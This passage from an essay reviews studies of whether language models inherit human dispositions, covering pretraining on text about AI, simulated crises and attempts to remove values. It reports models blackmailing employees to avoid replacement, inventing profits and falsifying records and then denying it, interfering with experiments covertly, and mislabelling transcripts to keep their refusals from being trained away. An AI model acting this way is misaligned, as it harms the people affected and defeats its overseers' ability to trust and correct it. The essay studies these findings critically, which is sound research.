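The first premise is hard to deny but incomplete. The same text records people sharing food and keeping promises, and it is full of disapproval of the ruthless. Even rank has a cooperative side. In his master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) tests whether models defer to one another, drawing on sociologists who think status hierarchies exist because people need each other's help and also have to settle who gets what. A model that absorbed human dispositions would therefore absorb a mixture, and the first premise doesn't establish which of them would show in its behavior.

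The second premise follows fairly directly from how pretraining works. Suppose that in a long email thread a manager learns that a colleague has applied for his job. The next message is either a friendly note to her or a complaint about her to their boss. A model that has learned nothing about the manager might give each a probability of 0.5, for an error of 0.69 either way. But suppose he has sounded jealous in earlier messages, and managers who sound like this complain 80% of the time. A model that gives the complaint a probability of 0.8 will have an error of 0.22 if he complains and 1.61 if he doesn't, for an average of about 0.50. Pretraining favours weights that track jealousy and what it leads to, because they reduce the error.

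Word associations might bring most of this gain without anything like an understanding of jealousy, but there is some evidence that models contain more than that. Researchers have found what they call persona vectors, patterns in a model's internal activity that go with a particular character trait. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a persona vector for self-preservation that correlated with how often models chose to harm others to avoid being shut down. Adjusting it changed that behaviour. So these models seem to have something that functions partly as a concept of self-preservation, whether or not it resembles ours.

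The third premise is much less secure. Crime novelists have to know how murderers think, but very few of them commit murder. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, will write both the jealous manager's complaint and his colleague's patient reply, and we can't infer from either message how the model itself tends to act. Moving from modelling to acting requires a reason why the model would behave like one of these people and not the other.

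Developers ask a model to play a particular character, usually an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) argue that what the model has read about such characters affects how it plays them. AI safety researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the aims its developers intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. When a base model acts as a character, it draws on a range of aligned and misaligned behaviour, which Tice and colleagues call its alignment prior. People have written a great deal about AIs that turn on their makers, from HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* to technical papers about deceptive models. If a model learns from this writing how AI assistants behave, it could come to behave as the writing predicts.

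### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens, used in a stage called midtraining, included longer and better documents. The models had the same design but were trained on different text about AI.

The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. This removed about 9% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining documents. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of these documents, an AI system in a high-stakes situation misbehaves, and in the other it behaves well, with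 an explanation of why it rejected the alternative. The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and plot summaries.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned action always offers something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from material on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles, with nearly 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. They did not cover the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, which the team held out to see whether any effect would carry over. Each model answered eight versions of every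 question, which combined four wordings with both orders of the options.

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and more than a quarter of a million pairs of better and worse responses. Most of this post-training came from Olmo 3. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices when the prompt identified the model as an AI. It also covers a fifth model, whose training included the documents about misbehaving AI only during midtraining.

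| What the model read about AI | Article questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Most of it filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Misbehaving AI added in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 47 | 41 |
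| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

The fall from 45% to 31% is good evidence that ordinary talk about AI affects how a model answers when told it is an AI. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering out bad ones, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions. The documents about misbehaving AI had less effect when the researchers spread them through all of pretraining, raising the figure to 51% on the article questions and leaving it unchanged on the others. Random answers would score 50%, so neither 45% nor 51% shows much preference for misbehaving. The 67% from the midtraining-only model is clearer evidence that text can push a model towards misconduct.

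The results after post-training partly support the fourth premise. Post-training barely changed the ordinary model's answers, and the pretraining text still made a large difference. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI.

But the model that had read about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary one, making misaligned choices 27% of the time against 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, though they say much about these dynamics remains unexplained. Their suggestion fits some earlier findings. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological weapons from pretraining produced models that lacked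 the dangerous knowledge and were hard to teach it later. Filtering out toxic text has protected models less durably against toxicity or going along with harmful requests, and training on harmful text has sometimes led to safer models. Perhaps a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If so, the amount of rivalry in the training text may be a poor guide to how much rivalry the finished assistant will show.

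The experiment tested models on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting over hours with real tools, something models of this size could not do. The researchers could do only one training run for each mixture. Their post-training left out reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mostly with toxicity and dangerous requests rather than seizing power, the subject of the questions. The synthetic documents also closely resembled the article questions. Ordinary fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well.

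For the inheritance argument, the experiment's most important limit is that it filtered out only discussion of AI. All the models were trained on just as much text about jealous managers, dynastic wars and playground bullies. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that text about a type of character affects how a model plays that type. No published experiment seems to vary the amount of human rivalry in the pretraining text and measure how competitive the model becomes. Such an experiment would be hard to run, because a filter that caught every account of rivalry would remove most of history and literature.

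The filtered model was trained on very little text about AI, yet it chose the aligned action in 69% of the article questions. Presumably the rest of its training text inclined it that way. It may have learned what people expect of a decent employee, or only that the more considerate of two options is usually the expected answer on a test. Either way, training on text mostly about humans didn't lead this model to prefer power when offered it.

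### Models facing replacement

People often make the inheritance claim about tests that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025 on "agentic misalignment", their term for harmful conduct by models that act on their own. The researchers tested 16 models in simulated crises. Typically, a model played an AI assistant that pursued a goal for a company and could read its emails. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced or that the company's plans conflicted with its goal. They also showed that an employee who might stand in its way was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cooperated.

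*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that instructions not to endanger people reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it, and that some models also resorted to it when their replacement would have had exactly the same goals. A system that cared only about its goals should have been indifferent to such a replacement, whereas a person would probably still mind losing a job to a like-minded successor. The second result therefore fits the inheritance argument better than the rival idea that self-preservation is purely an instrumental goal. But there are other possible explanations. The paper suggests that a model's ordinary helpfulness is a kind of appeasement that turns into coercion under threat.

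The scenarios have drawn considerable criticism. Summerfield and colleagues note that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of achieving the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the tests may have measured problem-solving rather than self-preservation, because harm was the only option that preserved the goal. Models sometimes justified their actions as good for the company rather than for themselves. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the property but has significant weaknesses. Their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. They also report the opposite concern, from Lynch and colleagues themselves, that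 such artificial settings could understate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

Summerfield and colleagues would like to see the same experiments run with more mundane stories. Suppose a researcher tells a model to recommend dessert A, then mentions that dessert B is better, and the model wavers between them. They argue that nobody would find this alarming, even though it has the same form as many reports of models resisting shutdown, because the model has received conflicting instructions in both cases. They compare the field to 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. Herbert Terrace, who was teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed recordings of the lessons and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

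Some popular evidence is weaker still. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay by Amanda Gefter, begins with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In it, GPT-4 hires a human through the website Taskrabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and claims to have a vision impairment. As Summerfield and colleagues explain, a researcher suggested using Taskrabbit and operated the website, because the model could not browse the internet. Gefter thinks such stories reveal more about us than about language models. But if Tice and colleagues are right, the stories also become training data and could help produce the behaviour they describe.

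Lu and colleagues gave their models more opportunity to behave well. In a small case study, four models each played a financial manager who had to read a company's accounts and report its profit or loss for five successive years. The prompt warned that repeated losses would lead to the model's dismissal, and made it clear that nobody might be checking its work. The company made money in the first two years, which all four models reported correctly, and then began to lose money. By the last year, three of the models each reported an invented profit in four runs out of five, and the fourth did so in two out of five. The models often altered the original records as well, and three of the four denied it when the researchers confronted them with proof.

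This study avoids the main complaint about the blackmail tests because an honest report was always possible. But the prompt mentioned both the threat and the lack of supervision, as a writer might when setting up a story about fraud.

The same team's larger test has a more serious problem of this kind. It gave 20 models 1,000 scenarios and asked each model to write a "superficial" thought for users to see and an "inner" thought that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose to save itself at others' expense in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Asking for a public thought and a secret one comes close to telling the model to make them conflict, so the 92.7% may largely reflect the format. Claude Opus 4.1 made the harmful choice in only 2.9% of its inner thoughts, although it declined to answer about a third of the time. Both models have presumably read a great deal of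 human text, so later training probably explains much of this difference.

None of these studies compares models trained on different texts. Even if a model did blackmail someone in order to survive, the behavior might have come from accounts of human blackmailers, from stories about machines, or from the model's reasoning about how to reach its goal.

### Rank and personality

In his thesis, Barkett tested for a more everyday disposition, deference to rank. He adapted a 1972 experiment in which people made a judgement, saw a partner's judgement and could then revise their own. In his version, two copies of the same small model, GPT-4.1-nano, separately rated how positive a film review was. Each copy then saw both ranks and both ratings and could revise its own rating. The copy labelled "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, while the copy labelled "senior expert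 and team leader" did so in 24%.

The results were less human-like when the partners differed in ability. Barkett paired the same model with an older and weaker one, GPT-3.5-turbo, which deferred in about three-quarters of trials whatever its rank. Giving the weaker model the senior title did not make the stronger one defer to it the way people often defer to an incompetent boss, and the two models deferred to each other about equally. Calling a model a junior trainee is also close to telling it to defer, so the first result may only show that the model follows instructions. If these models did inherit something from human hierarchies, it looks more like politeness toward superiors than ambition, since yielding to a superior does not show a wish to become one.

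Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, studied narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends), which psychologists call the Dark Triad. The team gave 318 people questionnaires, moral dilemmas, and games involving risk and deception to see how those with these traits behave. They then fine-tuned advanced language models on items from personality questionnaires. As few as 36 items changed the models' behaviour on tests that the items did not cover, and the changes closely resembled the pattern in antisocial people.

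Thirty-six questionnaire items contain very little information about how a manipulative person would handle a moral dilemma. The models must already have had most of the pattern, and pretraining is the obvious source. This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, because it suggests that the models had learned which antisocial traits and behaviours go together in people. It supports the third premise less, because the researchers deliberately brought the pattern out. A model that can easily become Machiavellian isn't Machiavellian yet, though careless use of it may be risky.

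Tice and colleagues also gave their models a personality test. The base model trained on almost no text about AI scored higher on the Dark Triad traits than the one trained on ordinary text. They think the higher scores probably reflect answers closer to chance, rather than a darker character, because the model had learned so little about how an AI should behave. Post-training then removed most of the differences between the models. Small models like these can also change their answers when the options are reordered, so the team averaged over several versions of each question.

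### Playing a part

Someone could accept nearly all of this evidence and still deny that any model has inherited a human value. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to a skilled actor. An actor can play a convincing gangster, even when improvising, but we can't learn from the performance what he believes or wants, or how he will treat his friends after the show. On this view, a model that writes a blackmail note has recognised what sort of story it is in and written the next scene, so it doesn't follow that the model wants to survive, even though the character may.

 

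The comparison works well for a model that only writes fiction. But a model with access to a company's email can send the note, and the employee who opens it is harmed just as much if the sender was playing a part. The same is true of investors who rely on an invented profit. If a system reliably takes on the role of a blackmailer or a fraudster when its circumstances suggest it, the system has a disposition in the sense that matters to the people it deals with.

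An actor has values of his own, which usually stop him from behaving like his character offstage. It isn't clear that a language model has anything like this. The polite assistant is also a character, which the model learned to play in post-training. Anyone who dismisses the blackmail as acting should therefore dismiss the politeness for the same reason.

The distinction still matters for predicting what a system will do. If the model is playing a role when it blackmails, the behaviour should depend on cues and become rare when the scene is dull or offers an easy way out. If the model has a standard of its own that ranks survival above honesty, the behaviour should appear in many settings, including ones that don't resemble a thriller. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* recounts that, in the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often when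 its written reasoning treated the situation as real. This counts against the view that it was only playing along with an obvious test. But researchers disagree about how well a model's written reasoning reflects what produces its answers, and a character in a thriller would also believe that the danger was real.

Developers may be able to deal with a role by changing the instructions or giving the model a better character to play, but they would have to change the weights to remove a standard that the model applies in every role. They therefore have a practical reason to find out whether a disposition is part of a role or such a standard.

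## What happens when developers try to take values out

A developer who wants a model without some human value can leave the relevant material out of the training data, build the training data from other texts, use further training to override what the model has learned, or alter a finished model. Any of these might erase the value, hide it, or replace it with another.

### Leaving material out

Leaving material out of the training data seems the surest method, because a model can't learn from a text it never received. Filtering out writing about AI made Tice and colleagues' models choose misconduct less often. But values are hard to filter out, because someone has to build a filter that recognises them.

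Filtering training text is hard even when the only criterion is its date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model meant to have no information from after 1930. Its developers filtered the training text with a program they wrote to detect anachronistic phrases. An early version could still name the US president of 1936 and some of his New Deal laws, and the released version has a little information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated files, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

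With enough work, one could establish when a footnote was written, but it is much less clear how to establish whether *Macbeth* promotes ambition or warns against it. Anyone building a filter for ambition would have to decide, and the filtered corpus would reflect their judgement.

### Training on older texts

Levine and his co-authors mainly wanted a different corpus rather than a cleaner one. They trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works from 1930 had just come out of copyright in the United States. All of the text had to be transcribed from paper, and scanning errors made it less useful for training. In their tests, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions got only 30% of the benefit of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.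 Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

They then had to train the model to hold a conversation. The usual post-training examples would have taught it modern ideas of how a chat assistant behaves, so they took their first examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and collections of fables. Next, talkie answered a range of made-up requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, rated how well it followed instructions. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 over this stage of training. The last round used conversations between talkie and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

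Levine and colleagues say that the modern judge's feedback inevitably made talkie's behaviour anachronistic. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this stage. Listicles are harmless, but a judge's preferences about deference or frankness could shape the model in the same way. The team hopes to use its own historical models as judges in future.

The makers also warn that talkie "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on" and may offend people. This is a disclaimer, not a measurement. They trained a modern twin on web text, using the same design and amount of computation, but they compared the two models on knowledge, language and arithmetic, not on values. Anyone who wants to make other comparisons can download the twin from the project's download page, talkie-lm.

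Other historical models provide some direct evidence. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model produced a hostile stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one imitated a demographic study and invented contradictory figures. Given the neutral opening of a news report, the larger model wrote a birth notice. The paper acknowledges that the phrase about Galicia names the topic, so the result shows only that the models can produce such text when prompted for it. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that a model trained on British-era texts from 1800 to 1875 preserved the period's prejudices about empire and gender, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns of similar prejudices about gender, ethnicity and rank in a model of classical Chinese.

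Changing the corpus therefore seems to replace a model's values. A model trained without any modern arguments for equality between men and women still picks up an attitude to the subject, because people in 1875 also wrote about men and women, and it learns from their writing.

### Training over what a model has learned

Most developers keep the modern corpus and rely on post-training to correct what the model picked up from it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in simulated crises. They began with three hypotheses about the cause:

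1. The training in good conduct had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. The model had drawn a bad lesson from other training, such as training in useful skills.
3. The safety training hadn't covered situations of this kind, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it had learned from text.

They now think the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, while in the tests the model acted on its own. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. One would expect this if safety training had tied good conduct to a particular character, although the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The team also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that behaves well. Misalignment fell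 significantly, even though the later training stayed the same and the stories weren't about blackmail.

This is decent evidence for the pretraining prior, but it isn't conclusive, because the stories might have outweighed a bad habit from post-training just as well as one from science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues argue against the first two hypotheses partly on the basis that the models kept improving during reinforcement learning. But those runs used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether training in coding or other skills had caused the bad behavior.

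The team then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests and always showed the AI behaving well. The average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Next, they instructed the model that wrote the examples to think about ethics, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI in the new examples behaved no better than before, but it now gave ethical reasons for its actions. Training on these examples reduced misconduct to about 3%.

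A model trained on examples so close to a test may learn little beyond the test. Anthropic used similar examples to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models. The researchers had more success with conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misconduct.

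In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In many of the stories the team wrote, the AI sets healthy boundaries, stays calm and doesn't berate itself during ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers hoped the model would generalise as a healthy human mind might. If they are right about the cause, they countered one character from human fiction with a better one.

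The new character didn't fully take over, either. The models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic was judging its own models by standards it had written, largely with tests it had designed, and it has a commercial interest in the result. The paper is fairly candid about this kind of limit. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but warns that this doesn't guarantee safe behaviour outside those tests.

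### New values and new failures

Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), looked for other failures by testing models from six companies in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that it thinks would stop another model from withdrawing its consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in five.

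In another scenario, the founder of a failing company wants to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 falsified or deleted company records for him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In a third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 learned that its company was misreporting a safety result. After company leaders told it to drop the matter, it gave a frightened junior employee the evidence and helped her word a message to outsiders.

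A labelling experiment gives the clearest evidence about values. Researchers showed models 18 transcripts in which an AI refused to help with either mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress other AIs, and asked whether the AI had followed its instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when the prompt warned that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, and 17% of the time when the prompt attached that consequence to "compliant" instead. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74% and 3%. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23%, partly because several of them then declined to give a label.

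These models seem to have prioritized protecting the refusals over labelling them correctly. This priority probably comes from Anthropic's training, since GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave the wrong label only 1% to 14% of the time. But Lynch and colleagues chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and other companies' models might do as badly on other subjects. Similar caution applies to the rates in the workplace scenarios, because the team searched for situations that would produce failures and adapted them to particular models.

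A model that blackmails an engineer to avoid being replaced seems to act from self-interest, while one that mislabels a transcript to protect a refusal seems more to be acting from too much conscience. The second kind of failure would be unexpected if post-training had only removed bad values. It makes more sense if post-training added other values, which can also conflict with what people ask for.

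### One set of examples, two values

Developers can't always tell from their training examples which value they are putting in. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by training two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on different sets of documents about how it should behave. Both sets said that the model should prefer certain cheeses, but one explained this by the importance of affordability and the other by a fondness for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses those tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie.

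The first copy then preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, subjects the conversations never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that read the documents but skipped the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so both the documents and the conversations contributed.

This is another example of underdetermination. A preference for cream cheese could reflect thrift, patriotism, or just a liking for cream cheese, and what the model had read earlier determined how it generalised. A company that trains a model to refuse blackmail has the same problem, because the refusals could reflect respect for people's privacy or just a narrow habit of avoiding scenes that look like the test.

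Li and colleagues applied their method to this more serious case. They wrote documents explaining why a model shouldn't cling to its goals or its own existence. The documents drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, so they replaced a human attachment to survival with a human teaching about it. When the documents were combined with ordinary fine-tuning, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither worked nearly as well alone in the main comparison, although one model did about as well without the documents when it had many more examples with written reasoning.

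### Drifting back

If post-training only covers up what a model learned first, the earlier behaviour should be easy to bring back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this in several small models. Using a model doesn't make it drift, since its weights stay fixed, but later training for another purpose can change them.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, then on a smaller number of negative examples. The models trained on the most positive examples were the most positive at first, but they also became less positive fastest. The researchers call this steep early fall "rebound" and think the decline then slowed because the models were close to their pretrained behaviour. A test of safe and unsafe conversation showed the same pattern. Rebound was stronger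 in larger models, the largest of which had seven billion weights, and in models with more pretraining.

They also saved copies of several models at successive points in fine-tuning. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one always left a smaller error than the reverse, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). They take this as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. A simpler explanation could be that the later copy had already passed through the earlier one's state.

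Ji and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why this happens. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining corpus of size D₁ and a small fine-tuning set of size D₂, and then receives a little new data. Under their assumptions, its fit to each of the older sets gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to the size of that set:

loss of fit to fine-tuning data ÷ loss of fit to pretraining data ≈ D₁ / D₂.

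If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning dataset, the model loses what it learned in fine-tuning roughly a thousand times as fast as what it learned in pretraining. The proof gives this ratio only to an order of magnitude. It treats the model as if it had learned all the data together, whereas developers train in stages, and it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data.

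In these experiments, fine-tuning probably hid much of the earlier behaviour without erasing it. The results are weaker evidence about today's models, which are far larger and go through much longer post-training. Anthropic's improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but that training pushed in the same direction, so it was a weak test of whether they would last.

### Retraining someone else's model

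A company can also alter a finished model that another company has released. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and users soon noticed how it handled subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) call this local censorship, meaning that a model avoids properly answering a question that comparable models answer. They collected 10,030 prompts that had this effect on R1. It openly refused fewer than 3% of them and answered the rest with stock responses favourable to China.

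Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to remove the censorship. It named the result R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The political reference is odd because the release page, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, says the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It said that finding good answers to train on was one of the hardest parts, but it hasn't disclosed exactly where they came from. This is a serious omission because those answers taught the model what to say in place of its old ones.

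The model's behaviour did change. In an example from eWeek, the original R1 was asked a question that called for a financial forecast involving Taiwan. It repeated China's claim to the island and made no forecast, while R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis that included the risk of Chinese retaliation against American companies. Perplexity tested its model on more than 1,000 examples of its own, and Naseh and colleagues later found no censored answers to their 10,030 prompts.

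But uncensored answers aren't always correct. For 600 of the prompts, the same researchers compared R1 1776's answers with full answers they had obtained from the original R1. Two OpenAI models judged factual accuracy and preferred the original's answers in 58% and 62.5% of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. One of the judges found both claims false. Both exaggerate Qin's prominence as an opponent of the government, though a single example isn't enough to establish a slant.

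To look for bias, the team checked whether the original or the retrained R1 gave answers closer to those of a third OpenAI model, which they treated as relatively unbiased about China. The original R1's answers were closer 70% of the time. This shows that retraining moved R1's answers away from the OpenAI model's, but an American company's model may have biases of its own. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem, because it measured how far R1's answers on China departed from those of other models. It acknowledges that most of these models were Western and that a different selection could give different results.

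Nobody seems to have established that R1 1776 has a pro-Western slant, but it does have a new standard, which is to answer political questions openly even when the answer embarrasses the Chinese government. I would not equate this with censorship, since a reader who wants to know what happened in 1989 is plainly better served by an answer. But Perplexity still chose the standard, and someone chose the answers used to train the model to follow it.

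The retraining had replaced the censorship in ordinary use, but enough of it remained in the weights to come back by accident. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered questions on the censored topics at full numerical precision but refused them again when compressed to save memory. Compression changes the weights only slightly, and nobody intended it to affect the model's political answers. Perplexity had fixed the problem in its own service by April 2025.

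### What would show that a value is absent

A blackmail rate of zero doesn't prove that a developer has erased a model's tendency to put its own survival above honesty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of zero, but Lynch and colleagues report that it rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Interfering with a model's internals might disturb other things too, but the natural reading is that the model still had the tendency and didn't express it when it recognised a test.

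Testing the model in situations unlike any in its training, including dull ones that don't resemble a story about a dangerous AI, would give better evidence. The good conduct should also hold when the model has another name or plays another role, and when companies make ordinary changes after testing, such as compressing the model or training it further on unrelated work.

Researchers could also test how quickly the tendency returns. If a little training restores it in the treated model, but a similar model that never had it needs much more training to develop it, the treated model had presumably kept some of it. *Deep Ignorance* used resistance to relearning as evidence that models lacked knowledge of biological weapons. None of the studies of blackmail or censorship discussed here made such a comparison for a value. It would be difficult because any model trained on human text has been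 exposed to accounts of people saving themselves, which leaves no obvious unexposed model to compare with. Pairs of models that differ only in their training corpus, such as talkie and its modern twin, offer a starting point.

Researchers could also look inside the model for a concept of self-preservation and check whether it still affects the model's choices when the model faces replacement. Finding the concept alone wouldn't refute the developer's claim, since a model can represent a motive without acting on it.

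Even a model that passed all these tests might develop the tendency again without reading anything more about people, if it learned through trial and error to protect itself as a means to its other goals.

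## Whether competition and dominance arise without human examples

An AI system trained on nothing about people could not have learned rivalry from them, but it might still become competitive if rivalry has another source. Several well-known scientists think that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, and that a machine will therefore not have it unless somebody puts it there.

### Dominance as a product of natural selection

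In the 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator", the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, who were often violent primates and used their intelligence to gain social rank. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals and doesn't produce a wish to dominate any more than horns do. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so Zador and LeCun conclude that they have no such instinct and will pursue whatever goals people set.

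Their best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Presumably the two sexes are about equally clever, so the difference must come from what each stands to gain by fighting.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed mind needn't have those goals. His 2018 Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots* suggests that such a mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

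LeCun has repeated the argument many times since. In a 2024 interview with TIME, he said that evolution had hardwired a drive for domination into some humans because we are a social species, and that orangutans lack it because they live alone. (The 2019 article was more careful, mentioning that male orangutans sometimes fight over females.) He added of AI systems that "we set their goals", and that nobody would buy a machine built to dominate. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports a post in which he argued that AI isn't designed to fight humans for the same resources.

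However, LeCun doesn't always rely on machines lacking an urge to dominate. In posts that Futurism quotes, he predicted that AI assistants would have hardwired drives "to submit and not dominate". In 2025, he called for two main guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, which would do for machines what instincts do for animals (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*). It isn't obvious why a machine with no wish to dominate would need built-in submission. The likely reason is that such a machine can still be hard to control.

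Heylighen grounds the evolutionary argument in autopoiesis, the process by which living things keep producing their own parts. They die if it stops. Natural selection has given them internal mechanisms that lead them to good choices. An animal, for example, spits out a bitter berry without having to find out whether it is poisonous. Organisms that need the same food are rivals, so selection also favours those that get to it first. Heylighen thinks this is why social animals form pecking orders, in which the strongest eat first, and why people compete for wealth and status.

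An AI system, by contrast, produces answers for people and does not produce its own parts. Heylighen writes that if the electricity failed, the system would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. Developers and customers select AI systems for usefulness, so he thinks the systems are more likely to flatter people than to rule them.

These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence alone produces a desire for power, but weaker reasons to think that machines will lack one, because some other process might produce it. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. Both processes keep whatever succeeds. If a company rewards an assistant for pleasing its users, training will favour flattery, but someone could equally reward a program for beating its rivals.

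### Fetching the coffee

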